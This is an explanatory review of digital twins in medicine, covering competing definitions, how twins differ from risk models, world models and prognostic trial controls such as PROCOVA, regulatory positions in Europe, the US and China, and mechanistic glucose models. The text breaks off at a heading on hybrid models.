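# Digital twins in medicine: definitions, fitting a model to one patient, and the evidence for clinical use

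## What counts as a digital twin of a patient

A digital twin in medicine is a computer model of one patient, or of one of that patient's organs, that is fitted to the patient's own data, updated as the patient changes, and used to predict what a treatment would do. Digital twins have been tested in ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm in which an electrical wave keeps circling through damaged muscle. Cardiologists treat it by threading a catheter into the heart and burning the tissue responsible, which they may spend hours looking for. AP's *To fix a patient's irregular heartbeat, doctors first tested its digital 'twin'* (2026) describes a small trial at Johns Hopkins University in which engineers built a software model of each patient's ventricles from an MRI scan. They ran the electrical wave through the model, burned the suspect spot virtually, and checked for any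 new arrhythmia. The cardiologists then aimed only at the targets identified in the simulation.

Whether those hearts are digital twins depends on the definition, and they probably aren't under the strictest one in common use. The definition matters because the term suggests a model that follows the patient over time, and most products called digital twins don't do that.

### From aircraft to patients

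Michael Grieves introduced the idea in 2002 for manufactured products. It had three parts, a physical object, a virtual counterpart, and data passing both ways between them. NASA engineers named it the digital twin around 2010. They wanted a simulation of one vehicle that would use its sensor readings and the fleet's history to mirror what was happening to it. Much of the early work went into monitoring airframes and engines for maintenance. Parts of the idea are older than the name. As the US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) points out, weather forecasters had long combined their models with fresh observations.

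Medicine came late. Drummond and Gonsard (2024), in *Definitions and Characteristics of Patient Digital Twins Being Developed for Clinical Use*, found the first papers claiming a twin of a patient in 2019. There were three that year, and 32 in the first eight months of 2023. (All of this began before learned world models, AI models of how a situation changes under different actions, which *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) suggests as a predictive core for twins.)

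The idea of a digital twin is awkward to transfer from aircraft to patients, for reasons Drummond and Gonsard set out. People designed the aeroplane, so they know what every part is made of and how the parts fit together, but nobody knows a body that well. It is also much easier to add a sensor to a wing than to persuade a patient to wear one all day or have one implanted. Reinhard Laubenbacher of the University of Florida said at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Opportunities and Challenges for Digital Twins in Biomedical Research* (2023) that modellers have to reverse-engineer human biology, often from experiments on mice or tissue cultures.

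### The NASEM definition, taken apart

Most recent reviews start from the definition in the 2024 study by a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine (NASEM). The study defines a digital twin as "a set of virtual information constructs" that imitates a system's structure, context and behaviour, "is dynamically updated with data from its physical twin", can predict, and "informs decisions that realize value". It adds that two-way interaction between the virtual and the physical is central. The committee adapted most of this from an aerospace institute's definition. It added the requirement for prediction, and it added the sentence on two-way interaction because its hearings had shown that this needed to be stated explicitly.

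In medicine, the definition first requires the twin to represent a specific patient, or a specific organ or tumour in that patient, so a model of an average liver doesn't qualify.

The model also has to take in new data from that person, and how often is a matter of judgement. *Healthcare Digital Twins Across Scales* (Azamfirei, Bica and colleagues, 2026) suggests comparing the time between updates with the time horizon of the decision. A weekly update might be ample for adjusting a long-term medicine but useless in intensive care, so "continuously updated" means little without a specific decision in mind.

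A digital twin must predict something beyond the data already collected, so a dashboard of test results does not count. The prediction must also inform a decision that someone has to make.

The remaining requirement is that information flows in both directions. The flow from patient to model is easy to picture, as with scans, blood tests or a glucose sensor, but the flow back is harder. In engineering the model can control the machine directly, but in medicine a clinician usually stands in between, and the NASEM definition explicitly allows for that. Azamfirei and colleagues break the path into steps. Data pass between patient and model, software turns the output into a recommendation, a person decides whether it fits the case, and someone carries out the treatment, perhaps not quite as intended. Automated action skips the human decision. They also distinguish two-way data exchange from a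 closed loop, which requires that somebody acts and that the consequences come back as new data. A recommendation that a doctor reads and ignores is still flow from the model towards the patient, but it doesn't close the loop.

*A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications* (Tudor, Shargo and colleagues, 2025) describes a fentanyl model with a human in the loop. The patient's breathing rate and self-reported pain score update a simulation of how the drug moves from a skin patch into the blood. The simulation produces advice on doses and on when to change the patch, which the patient or physician can follow, alter or refuse.

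### One liver, four kinds of model

Tudor and colleagues use one example to explain several related terms. A program that predicts how a typical liver breaks down a certain drug is a general digital model. Entering one patient's enzyme activity makes it a personalised digital model, but it is still a digital model because no data reach it automatically afterwards.

If the patient then has weekly blood tests and each result updates the model, the model is a digital shadow. It follows changes in the liver but has no influence on the patient's care. If each update also produces a new medication recommendation and a clinician uses it, the shadow becomes a digital twin. The twin would be fully automatic if a device released the drug into the blood by itself. Researchers might also make many versions of the liver model with different settings to see how widely responses could vary. Those versions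 form a virtual patient cohort, which can be very useful for planning a drug study but doesn't track any actual patient.

The rate at which this patient's liver clears the drug is a parameter, meaning a quantity that the model treats as fixed over the period of interest. The amount of drug in the blood at this moment is part of the state, which changes over time. The distinction can blur when, for example, the liver is failing, because the clearance rate then drifts and the modeller has to keep re-estimating it, much like a state.

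A review preprint, *AI-Enabled Digital Twins in Healthcare* (2026), puts the common structure into two lines:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, ηₜ)

yₜ = g(xₜ, uₜ, εₜ)

Here x is the patient's state at time t, u is what the clinicians do, and y is what they measure. The Greek letters stand for influences that the model leaves out and for measurement errors. The first equation describes how the state changes over time, and the second relates the state to the measurements. The functions f and g contain the parameters. A simulator leaves the values of these parameters unspecified so that it can be run for many different patients. Nobody observes x directly, so a twin should keep a range of plausible states and narrow or shift that range with each new measurement.

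Choosing parameter values from one patient's measurements is called calibration, or fitting. Statisticians also use "calibration" to mean agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies in a group. If a risk model gives each of a thousand people a 20% chance of a heart attack and about 200 of them have one, the model is well calibrated at that level of risk. A developer can truthfully call a model "well calibrated" in one sense without having addressed the other, so it helps to ask which is meant.

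### How loosely people use the word

Tudor and colleagues reviewed 149 studies, published between 2017 and July 2024, that reported building or evaluating what they called a digital twin of a human or of part of one. They sorted the models by what each one did.

| Kind of model | What it does | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| General digital model | Describes a typical body or organ | 15 |
| Personalised digital model, no decision | Represents one person at one moment | 56 |
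| Personalised digital model, one decision | Supports a single choice for one person, then stops | 31 |
| Digital shadow | Keeps up with one person but informs no decision | 14 |
| Digital twin | Keeps up with one person and informs decisions as it goes | 18 |
| Virtual patient cohort | Simulates a group of patients | 15 |

Eighteen studies, or 12%, met the full definition. Seventeen of them left the decision to a person, and the other proposed an implantable defibrillator that would model the patient's heart and deliver shocks on its own. The count of 18 somewhat overstates the number of distinct models, since eight of the studies describe only three metabolic models between them. The percentages that Tudor and colleagues give for distinct models imply a total of about a dozen.

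Roughly two thirds of the 149 studies dealt with validation or uncertainty in some way, though only two used the phrase "verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification", the set of checks that NASEM treats as essential. Verification checks whether the software solves its equations correctly. Validation compares predictions with real observations that were not used in the fitting, and uncertainty quantification estimates how errors in the data, the parameters and the model's form affect the prediction. The quality of this work is a greater concern than how few studies used the phrase, because developers of data-driven models typically tested them on a held-back part of their own dataset, and mechanistic studies often stopped at a proof of concept.

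Drummond and Gonsard searched the literature up to August 2023 and found 80 distinct claimed digital twins. Seventy-eight (98%) were preclinical, and none had reached a trial of effectiveness. Data flowed both ways between patient and model in nine, only from patient to model in 58, and not at all in 13. There was also little agreement on what a digital twin is. Of the 55 papers that defined the term, 23 mentioned real-time updating and just eight mentioned two-way communication.

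Both reviews counted only papers that use the term "digital twin", so their totals exclude any system that works like a twin but goes by another name. The totals are better evidence of how the term is used than of how many working twins exist.

### Strict or broad

Drummond and Gonsard concluded that medicine can't yet meet the engineering definition and needs its own. Under their definition, a twin is a replica that people can look at, whether of a whole patient, one organ or another biological system. It holds several kinds of data about that patient and informs decisions. They drop the engineering requirements of constant updating and two-way data flow. They identified two types by statistically grouping the 80 claimed twins. Simulation twins are detailed models of anatomy and physiology, mostly for one-time use, such as a model heart on which doctors compare ablation strategies. Monitoring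 twins follow a patient through wearables and other repeated data, usually using machine learning and modeling little physiology. Their example is a picture of an asthmatic child's airways that uses data from a smart inhaler and a portable air-quality monitor.

The two definitions cover different systems, although people usually call this one broader. At the NASEM workshop, Laubenbacher counted the artificial pancreas as a twin because it reads a patient's glucose, recalibrates itself and sets the insulin dose. He said that a heart model used once for a decision is a personalised model, and becomes a twin only if somebody updates its calculations periodically. Drummond and Gonsard disagree on both. Their main example of a twin is a heart model, and they exclude the artificial pancreas because it has no viewable replica. Only 14 of the 80 claimed twins in their sample met their definition,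 and all 14 were simulation twins rather than monitoring twins.

There are good arguments for a looser definition. A hospital won't repeat a heart MRI every day, and a surgeon choosing where to burn heart tissue may need only one good answer. Tudor and colleagues favor the strict definition but concede that many of the problems in their 149 studies did not require a full twin. Drummond and Gonsard add that patients who hear the word "twin" will picture a likeness of themselves, so there is some case for calling a replica they can look at a twin.

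The main argument for a strict definition concerns how much testing a developer owes the user. A developer can test a one-off model once, but a model that keeps changing, and whose advice changes the patient who supplies its next data, needs checking for as long as it runs, a point NASEM's committee stresses. If both are called digital twins, a hospital may buy the second kind on evidence that suits only the first.

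*AI-Enabled Digital Twins in Healthcare* argues that a twin's validity depends on the scale of what it models. The heart and glucose control are favourable cases because their physiology is well understood, measurements are plentiful, and treatments act on the modelled quantities. In Alzheimer's disease, several different underlying conditions can fit the same scans and cognitive scores equally well. In addiction, monitoring can change the behaviour that the model is supposed to track. The review argues that a strict twin is unattainable even in principle for many such settings, and proposes the term "digital cousin" for a model that stays coupled to the patient but serves only particular decisions.

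This argument is persuasive about the limits, but it uses "strict" to mean a continuously synchronised replica complete enough for any decision, which NASEM never required. Willcox and Segundo (2024), the committee's chair and study director, write in *The role of computational science in digital twins* that an exact replica is not always necessary or even desirable, and that the model should be "fit for purpose". A twin that meets NASEM's definition may therefore already be an inexact copy. The argument is still useful because it raises the question of what a twin represents. A cardiac twin generally represents a few properties of a heart, such as its electrical stability or the strength of its contraction, and any confidence in the twin should be limited to those properties.

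On balance, the strict definition is better, as long as nobody treats it as a mark of quality, because it describes how a model is connected to a patient and not whether its predictions are right. Of the 18 studies that met it, ten used consumer-grade sensors and only one used imaging (a video signal). A diet app with a wristband can qualify when an intricate heart model does not, even though the heart model may be more trustworthy.

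### A checklist for anything called a twin

The answers to the first five questions determine what kind of model it is. The last two questions are based on the working definition in *Hepatobiliary cancers digital twins* (2026), which also requires predictive uncertainty and a clear record of inputs and updates.

1. Which person, and which part of that person, does it represent? If it describes a typical body it is a general model, and if it describes invented patients it is a virtual cohort.
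2. Which parameters come from this patient's own measurements, and which did the developers borrow from other people?
3. Do new data change the model after the first fit, and do they arrive soon enough for the decision? Without updates it is a personalised digital model.
4. What does it predict that the clinician can't already read off the chart?
5. Who does what differently because of the prediction, and does the result come back into the model? If nobody acts on it, it is at most a shadow.
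6. How uncertain is each prediction, and how did it compare with observations that the developers had not used for fitting?
7. Can an outsider see which data went in, and what changed at each update?

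## How a twin differs from a risk model, a world model and a trial control

Several other kinds of model make predictions from one patient's data, and developers often call these twins too. They differ from a twin, and from one another, in what they estimate.

A risk model estimates P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome Y among people who share the characteristics X. To build one, statisticians follow a large group, record who has the outcome, and fit a formula that links it to characteristics such as age and blood pressure. The model estimates a frequency, such as how many of 100 people with the same recorded characteristics will have a heart attack within a year if they receive the usual care for such people.

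A digital twin aims to estimate P(Y(a) | H), where H is everything measured about the patient so far and Y(a) is the outcome that would follow if clinicians gave treatment a. Statisticians call Y(a) a potential outcome. Each patient has one for every available treatment, but clinicians can observe only the one for the treatment they give.

### Two patients with the same risk

The numbers in this example are invented. Maria is 61 and recovering from a heart attack. A risk score gives her a 12% chance of another heart attack, a major bleed or death within a year. The score is accurate, because 120 of 1,000 earlier patients with the same score had one of those events. Nearly all of the 1,000 were on the standard anti-clotting drug. Maria's cardiologist wants to know whether to switch her to a stronger drug. Peter has the same score and his doctor faces the same choice.

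| | Risk score | Twin, standard drug | Twin, stronger drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 12% | 12% | 8% |
| Peter | 12% | 12% | 15% |

Maria's main danger is a clot in her new stent, and the stronger drug would prevent some of those clots. Peter has bled from his stomach before, and for him the extra bleeding would outweigh the benefit. If the twins' predictions are correct, Maria should switch to the stronger drug and Peter should stay on the standard one. The 12% figure is correct for both of them, but we can't use it to choose between the drugs because it only describes people on the standard drug.

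Adding the drug to X and comparing the two rates won't reliably fix this, because of confounding. Doctors may give the stronger drug to the patients they worry about most, so the people taking it can do worse even if it helps.

In practice doctors get around the problem reasonably well by combining the risk score with the average result of a randomised trial. If a trial found that the stronger drug cuts these events by a quarter, a 12% risk becomes 9%. That calculation is simple and rests on solid evidence, but the result is the same for Maria and Peter. A twin improves on it only if patients' responses differ from the average in a way that the twin can predict, which is a demanding requirement. A twin with wrong numbers in its last column would be worse than the score. For some decisions, such as whom to see first in a busy clinic, P(Y | X) may be enough.

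### World models and forecasters

A world model is a learned rule for what happens next. Given the present state x and an action a, it returns a range of possible next states:

xₜ₊₁ ~ P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ)

A world model predicts a patient's next state, as the function f does in the first section's equations. In a physiological simulator, people write f from what they know about hearts or glucose, whereas in a world model, software learns it from many patients' records or scans. Users can feed each predicted state back in as the next starting point to simulate months of illness under one treatment plan, then repeat the simulation under another. Errors carry over from step to step, so a small mistake in the first week can be a large one by the sixth month.

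A model that leaves out the action is a forecaster, P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), which predicts how a patient's record is likely to continue. Most medical models described as steps towards a twin are closer to forecasters. Three examples from 2025 show their range.

In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko and colleagues (2025) built Delphi-2M, a model of disease histories covering more than 1,000 diseases. It predicts the next diagnosis and its timing, much as a language model predicts the next word. They trained it on about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a long-running British health study, and tested it without changes on 1.9 million people in Denmark. The usual measure of accuracy for such a model is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a person who goes on to get the disease above one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Delphi-2M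 averaged about 0.76 in Britain and 0.67 in Denmark.

Its inputs are past diagnoses, sex, body mass index, smoking and alcohol. They don't include medicines or operations, so a user has no treatments to vary. Changing the smoking entry from "smoker" to "non-smoker" would change the predicted risks. But that change reflects the difference between smokers and non-smokers, and doesn't predict what would happen if this smoker quit.

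*Large language models forecast patient health trajectories enabling digital twins* (Makarov, Bordukova and colleagues, 2025) presents DT-GPT, a language model that forecasts patient records. The researchers further trained an existing biomedical language model on the records, written out as text, of 16,496 people with lung cancer, 35,131 in intensive care and 1,140 in an Alzheimer's study. DT-GPT's average error in predicting later laboratory values and test scores was 3.4%, 1.3% and 1.8% lower than that of the best competing method in those three groups. These gains are small, and the competing models are not called twins. Treatments can appear in the text, but the accuracy figures cover only what happened to patients under the care they received, so a model could score well and still be wrong about what another drug would have done.

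Of the three, only the image model in *Medical World Model* (2025), by Yang, Wang and colleagues, has an explicit action. It simulates liver cancer treated by chemoembolisation, in which doctors deliver chemotherapy through an artery and block the tumour's blood supply. The model, trained on scans from before and after treatment, uses a pre-treatment CT scan and a proposed treatment plan to generate an image of the tumour after treatment. Another model estimates survival from that image and ranks the plans. The developers tested whether radiologists could tell simulated tumours from real ones. They also found that doctors who used the system chose the best protocol more accurately, improving their F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missed choices, by 13%.

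This is a true world model, and it estimates something much closer to what a twin needs. But the tests are weaker than they seem, because a radiologist can judge whether a simulated tumour looks real but not whether this patient's tumour would have looked like that under a treatment plan nobody carried out.

Any of these could become part of a twin. Delphi-2M would first need to include treatments among its inputs. All three would need a stated uncertainty for each patient and evidence that changing the treatment in the model changes the prediction by the right amount. They would also need to be connected to care, so that new results update the prediction and a clinician acts on it. Building that connection is mostly engineering. The evidence about treatment is much harder to get, and more records of the same kind won't necessarily supply it, because doctors' reasons for choosing each treatment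 would still influence the data.

### "Digital twins" in drug trials

Drug companies use the term more narrowly, for a model that forecasts how a trial participant would fare on the control treatment, usually a placebo. The model makes this forecast once, from measurements taken before treatment starts. Developers don't update it afterwards, so under the strict definition it is a personalised digital model and not a twin.

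In the notation above, the forecast estimates P(Y(control) | X), which is one column of the table for Maria and Peter. This column is easier to learn than the one for a new drug, because past trials randomly assigned thousands of people to a placebo and there is no comparable data for the new drug.

The best-known method is prognostic covariate adjustment, which the American company Unlearn developed under the name PROCOVA. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022), from the European Medicines Agency, sets out three steps. The developers train a model on historical patients to predict the outcome on the control treatment. The trial's statisticians then use the expected accuracy of that model when they work out how many participants to recruit. Once the trial is over, they estimate the drug's effect with a linear regression:

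Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂m + error

Y is each participant's outcome, T is 1 for people on the drug and 0 for controls, and m is the forecast, also called the prognostic score. The estimate of β₁ is the treatment effect. This is analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), which statisticians have long used to adjust for things like age or how ill people were at the start. PROCOVA adds a covariate that can condense many measurements, even a brain scan, into one number.

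The gain comes from removing noise. Participants in a trial differ for all sorts of reasons unrelated to the drug, and those differences make its effect harder to see. If the forecast has a correlation ρ with the real outcome, it accounts for a share ρ² of the variance and leaves 1 − ρ². For a trial with n people in each of two equal arms and an outcome variance of σ²,

Var(β₁ estimate) ≈ (2σ²/n) × (1 − ρ²)

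A trial can therefore reach the same precision with n multiplied by 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.75, so a trial that needed 1,000 people needs 750. A correlation of 0.3 reduces n by only 9%, while 0.7 reduces it by nearly half.

Those figures overstate the method's benefit because they compare it with no adjustment at all, and a competent statistician would adjust for something anyway. If the baseline severity score alone has a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome, ordinary ANCOVA already lowers the factor to 0.84. Going from 0.84 to 0.75 saves another 11%, rather than 25%. The EMA therefore asks companies to justify the method's advantage over ordinary adjustment, and expects an advantage mainly where the relation between the measurements and the outcome isn't linear.

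The correlation may also be lower in the new trial than in the historical data, particularly if the model has overfitted, meaning it has learned quirks of its training patients. Under the PROCOVA handbook, statisticians therefore multiply ρ by a deflation factor before they calculate the sample size. Lowering ρ from 0.5 to 0.45 cuts the saving from 25% to about 20%. Without this step, the trial may be too small to give a clear answer.

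### Why a bad forecast does little harm in a randomised trial

An AI forecast can be used in the main analysis of a drug trial without biasing the estimate of the drug's effect, because the forecast uses only information from before participants were randomly assigned to groups. People with optimistic forecasts, or badly wrong ones, therefore end up in both arms in about equal proportions. If every forecast is five points too high, the error is the same in both arms and cancels in the comparison. If the forecasts are pure noise, ρ is zero and the trial needs as many participants as it would without them, but the estimate is still sound.

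EMA accepted this argument, stating in its opinion that the rate of false positives, the absence of bias and the coverage of confidence intervals don't depend on how good the prognostic model is. This holds only if the trial is reasonably large, the score is fixed without using the trial's data, and the two groups either are equal in size or have equally variable outcomes.

The protection disappears when forecasts replace the control group. Huxiu's *“AI医生”卖不出去，“AI患者”却已经被标到了260多万* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, presents this as the ideal. In its example, a company studying a rare disease needs 200 patients but can find only 100, so it gives all of them the drug, builds a digital twin of each, and uses the twins as the control group.

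Suppose, for example, that the model learned from older trials in which people on placebo lost five points a year on a memory test. Care has improved since, and similar people now lose four. The company tests a drug that does nothing, so its patients lose four points. Their twins are forecast to lose five, so the drug seems to have saved a point. In a randomised trial, the real controls would also have lost four points, and the estimated effect would be about zero even though every forecast was wrong by a point. Adding patients to the twin study would only make the false result look more certain.

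As a compromise, a company can keep a smaller control group and supplement it with historical patients. In its application to the EMA, the company behind PROCOVA argued that such borrowing generally increases a trial's power but can't strictly control the false-positive rate, which makes it less suitable for the late trials that decide whether a drug is approved. The company had a product to promote, but its statistical point is right. When past patients stand in for present ones, the result depends on how similar the two groups are, which nobody can fully check from the measurements alone.

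Some researchers apply the word "twin" to an entire trial. *A novel digital twin strategy* (2026) describes a generative model, RCT-Twin-GAN, that produces a synthetic copy of a trial with the patient mix of another population. The paper uses two trials of intensive blood-pressure treatment, SPRINT and ACCORD. SPRINT found a clear benefit, with a hazard ratio of 0.75 for cardiovascular events. ACCORD, whose participants had diabetes, did not (0.88, with a confidence interval that included no effect). A synthetic SPRINT with ACCORD's patient mix gave a hazard ratio of 0.79, and a synthetic ACCORD with SPRINT's mix gave 0.87.

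So each synthetic trial kept the result of the trial it came from, whichever patients it was meant to represent. The recorded differences between the patients may not explain why the trials disagreed, or the model may largely reproduce the treatment effect in its training data. SPRINT excluded people with diabetes, so its data contain no direct evidence of how they would have responded. In either case, this is a tool for asking whether a trial's average result carries over to another population, and it doesn't predict any one patient's response.

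### What the regulators have accepted

The agency's medicines committee adopted the European opinion in September 2022. It covers only phase 2 and phase 3 randomised trials with continuous outcomes, such as the change in a test score, and not outcomes such as death or relapse. The supporting evidence consisted of mathematical proofs, simulations and a re-analysis, with two different prognostic models, of one completed phase 3 trial in Alzheimer's disease.

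EMA qualified the statistical procedure but declined to qualify any method of building the prognostic model, the part people call the twin. It also declined to comment on how precise such models are in general, because some diseases may not be predictable enough and a change in standard treatment can make old data useless. Companies have to argue for each trial that their model is precise enough.

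The committee also had technical reservations. A prognostic score's weights are already fixed, whereas ordinary ANCOVA fits its weights to the trial's own participants, so a simple adjustment can outperform a sophisticated score whose weights don't suit the new population. Including the score alongside measurements already used to calculate it can reduce precision, and the committee wanted more research on that. It also said companies shouldn't use the same regression to estimate effects in subgroups. The trial still has to be big enough for its other purposes, which would include finding side effects.

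In June 2026 regulators in the United States and China each published a document that was much more cautious about digital twins than the press coverage, which treated both as endorsements. Yicai Global's *Digital Twins Push Into Clinical Trials, but Data, Regulation Hold the Key* (2026) reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed evidence from models to support its decisions, and that five days later China's drug regulator and three other departments had encouraged the use of virtual patients to test treatment plans before real trials.

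The American document is FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), which isn't binding. It is the US edition of a text that regulators and companies agreed on through the International Council for Harmonisation. EMA's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) gives 23 January as the date of European adoption. The FDA document's list of methods includes disease progression models and machine learning but not digital twins. However, the list is open-ended, and a prognostic model could come under either heading.

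M15 mostly tells companies how to justify relying on a model. They state the question and the context of use, meaning the model's exact role in answering it. They then rate the model's influence on the decision (low, medium or high) and the consequence of a wrong decision, and combine the two into a rating of model risk. The higher the risk, the more checking the model needs. FDA adds that influence is generally high when the model is the only evidence for a decision. A prognostic score in a randomised trial would probably rate low on influence, because the trial still has a real control group for comparison. A set of twins that replaced the control group would rate much higher. M15 doesn't forbid replacing the control group in this way, but it would require far more checking of the model. That January, the two agencies had also issued ten joint principles for AI-generated evidence about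 medicines (FDA, 2026).

Yicai Global doesn't name the Chinese document reported to encourage digital twins, but the date and issuing bodies point to the revised Good Clinical Practice, China's rules for running drug trials. According to Wang and Gao (2026), in *Navigating the New GCP*, the drug regulator (NMPA) and three other agencies released the revision on 8 June, and it took effect on 1 September. If this is the document the press meant, it doesn't contain the reported encouragement. In translation, NMPA's *Good Clinical Practice for Drug Clinical Trials (Revised 2026)* (2026) doesn't mention virtual patients or digital twins. The closest provision is Article 13, which requires any new technology or method in a trial to meet ethical, scientific and legal requirements. NMPA's *Question and Answer Document on Good Clinical Practice for Drug Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that the revision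 supports new technologies by setting the boundaries for their use.

### How much companies use them

Commercial interest is growing. The founder of a medical modelling company told Yicai Global that four groups of clients had asked for AI virtual patients in the space of a month. Qilu Hospital of Shandong University planned to spend CNY2.6 million (about $390,000) on a "virtual clinical trial" system. A second industry figure told Huxiu that companies are mostly limited to using the technology in very early research, such as refining a trial's entry criteria, because regulators haven't settled how much real evidence it may replace. Both sources spoke under pseudonyms, and the founder sells this kind of model.

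Huxiu also cites Unlearn's results, in which control groups were 23% smaller in an Alzheimer's trial and 38% smaller in Parkinson's disease. If the two arms were originally equal in size and only the control arm shrank, those figures mean about 12% and 19% fewer participants overall. Such a reduction is still useful in a slow and expensive trial, and fewer people receive a placebo. But the arms are then unequal in size, so the standard guarantee against false positives depends on outcomes being equally variable in both.

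Attempts to replace controls are at an earlier stage. Bayer began work on a virtual control group with Helsinki University Hospital and Aalto University in 2021, but Huxiu reports that the AI of the time limited its progress. In October 2026, Boehringer Ingelheim and Microsoft announced a study of whether twins could support synthetic or hybrid control arms, starting with lung disease. Move the Needle's *Boehringer Ingelheim and Microsoft explore digital patient twins for drug trials* (2026) describes it as a feasibility study, with prototypes still to be developed.

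Even the use that regulators accept seems uncommon. According to notes from a May 2026 meeting between European regulators and industry statisticians, few submissions combine several measurements into a single prognostic index, and few use machine learning (EFSPI, 2026). A charter from EFSPI, a European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians, mentions that EMA's methodology working party had tentatively planned a question-and-answer document on such covariates for 2026.

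## Stating the decision and choosing the simulation model

Drug regulators ask companies to state what question a model will be used to answer before discussing the model. Anyone building a digital twin should start the same way, because a model that is good enough for one decision can be useless for another.

A decision statement covers the options, the patients, the quantity to predict, the time horizon and the consequences of being wrong. In an invented example for a glucose twin, a woman with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes almost no insulin, must choose an insulin dose between 4 and 10 units before a dinner containing 70 grams of carbohydrate. For each dose, the twin must predict her blood glucose over the next five hours. She wants it to stay between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

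A prediction error is more dangerous when glucose is low than when it is high. *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments* (Visentin, 2016) explains that the brain runs mainly on glucose and can't store more than a few minutes' supply, so a fall below 70 mg/dL is urgent. High glucose mostly does its damage over years, to the eyes, kidneys and limbs. If the twin predicts 110 mg/dL and the true value is 60, the patient may lose consciousness without warning. If it predicts 200 and the true value is 250, she probably just needs some more insulin later. An average error counts these two 50 mg/dL errors equally, so the developer should write down in advance which mistakes matter most.

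It also helps to write down how the patient makes the decision now. Many people on insulin calculate their mealtime dose by dividing the grams of carbohydrate in the meal by a personal ratio. At 10 grams per unit, a meal with 70 grams of carbohydrate needs 7 units. A twin is worth using only if it gives better doses than this calculation.

Two decisions about the same organ can need quite different models. The heart is a good example:

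| | Where to burn tissue to stop a fast rhythm | Whether to put a stent in a narrowed artery |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | People with scarred heart muscle and repeated episodes | People with chest pain and a narrowing on a scan |
| Quantity to predict | Whether an electrical wave can still circle after the burn | The drop in blood pressure across the narrowing |
| Time horizon | Months or years after the procedure | The patient's condition now |
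| Cost of being wrong | The rhythm returns, or healthy muscle is lost | A needless stent, or an untreated blockage |
| Model | Electrical activity spreading through scarred muscle | Blood flowing through the artery |

Neither the electrical model nor the flow model is a better model of the heart in general, because they require different details. The electrical model requires a map of the scar but can usually omit the blood, while the flow model can omit the scar but requires the exact inner shape of the artery. *Technologies, Clinical Applications, and Implementation Barriers of Digital Twins in Precision Cardiology* (Sarani Rad, Bitaraf and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 studies of heart twins. It found electrical models in 19 studies and structural models, which calculate how heart muscle or vessel walls deform, in ten. Some studies combined the two.

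A candidate model needs an input for every option in the decision and an output for the quantity that matters. This requirement rules out many models before anyone compares their accuracy.

### Equations from physiology

A mechanistic model is a set of equations based on what people know about the body. The standard example in diabetes is the minimal model of glucose and insulin, which Richard Bergman and Claudio Cobelli worked out in 1978. In *Origins and History of the Minimal Model of Glucose Regulation*, Bergman (2021) recalls that earlier models were either too simple to match the data or too complex for anyone to determine their parameters. He and Cobelli wanted the simplest model that agreed with known physiology, reproduced their measurements, and had parameters they could calculate from one test on one person.

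In that test, a clinician injects glucose into a vein and takes frequent blood samples for about three hours. The model has two equations:

dG/dt = −p₁(G − G₀) − XG

dX/dt = −p₂X + p₃(I − I₀)

- G is the concentration of glucose in the blood, in mg/dL, and dG/dt is how fast it changes per minute.
- I is the concentration of insulin in the blood.
- G₀ and I₀ are the person's baseline levels of glucose and insulin.
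- X is the strength of insulin's action on glucose, which lags behind the insulin in the blood.
- p₁ is the rate at which glucose returns to baseline without any extra insulin. Bergman named this "glucose effectiveness".
- p₂ is the rate at which insulin's action fades.
- p₃ is how strongly extra insulin in the blood builds up that action.

G and X make up the state, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are parameters. The model takes measured insulin, I, as an input and produces a glucose curve. Using measured insulin meant that Bergman and Cobelli did not have to model the pancreas, which would have been harder.

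In an invented example, if baseline glucose is 90 mg/dL, the current level is 190, and p₁ is 0.02 per minute, the first term lowers glucose by 0.02 × 100 = 2 mg/dL each minute. If X is 0.01 per minute, insulin lowers it by another 0.01 × 190 = 1.9. If insulin stays at a constant level above baseline, X settles at (p₃/p₂)(I − I₀), so the ratio p₃/p₂ is the person's insulin sensitivity. Someone with half the sensitivity would have half the X at the same insulin level, and glucose would fall by about 3 mg/dL a minute instead of 3.9.

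Bergman and Cobelli included X because they couldn't reproduce the measured curves without a delay in insulin's effect. Later experiments traced the delay to the slow passage of insulin from the blood into the fluid around the cells. Much of the appeal of a mechanistic model is that its failures can reveal missing physiology. Such a model is also safer for predicting the effects of doses the patient has never tried, provided the equations still hold at those doses.

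These models fail when the equations leave out something that matters for the decision, or when a supposedly fixed parameter changes. The minimal model can't guide a decision about dinner as it stands, because it includes neither glucose from food nor injected insulin. *Control of blood glucose induced by meals for type-1 diabetics* adds a term for glucose from food and a third equation for injected insulin. *Interpretable Mechanistic Representations for Meal-level Glycemic Control in the Wild* (2023) represents digestion as a more gradual process. It covers people who still make insulin, and since nobody measures their insulin in daily life, the model assumes that it rises in proportion to glucose. Each extension makes the model more relevant but adds another assumption, and the parameters remain hard to estimate outside a laboratory, according to the 2023 paper.

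### Models learned from records

A data-driven model replaces the equations with a pattern that software finds in past data. In diabetes, the inputs are usually glucose sensor readings, meals, doses and activity, and the output is a future glucose level or a risk. The developer doesn't have to understand digestion or insulin, but must assume that new patients and situations resemble those in the training data.

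That assumption often fails. In their review *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude that data-driven models transfer poorly between sites and populations. They add that many models that ignore physiology perform far worse for individuals than their average scores suggest.

Confounding makes the problem worse when the decision is about treatment. People take their largest insulin doses with their largest meals, so unless the meal data are very good, a neural network can learn that insulin raises glucose. Its forecasts might still be accurate, but using it to choose the dinner dose would be dangerous. The same network could be adequate for deciding whether to sound an alarm because glucose will probably be low in half an hour.

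### Hybrid models

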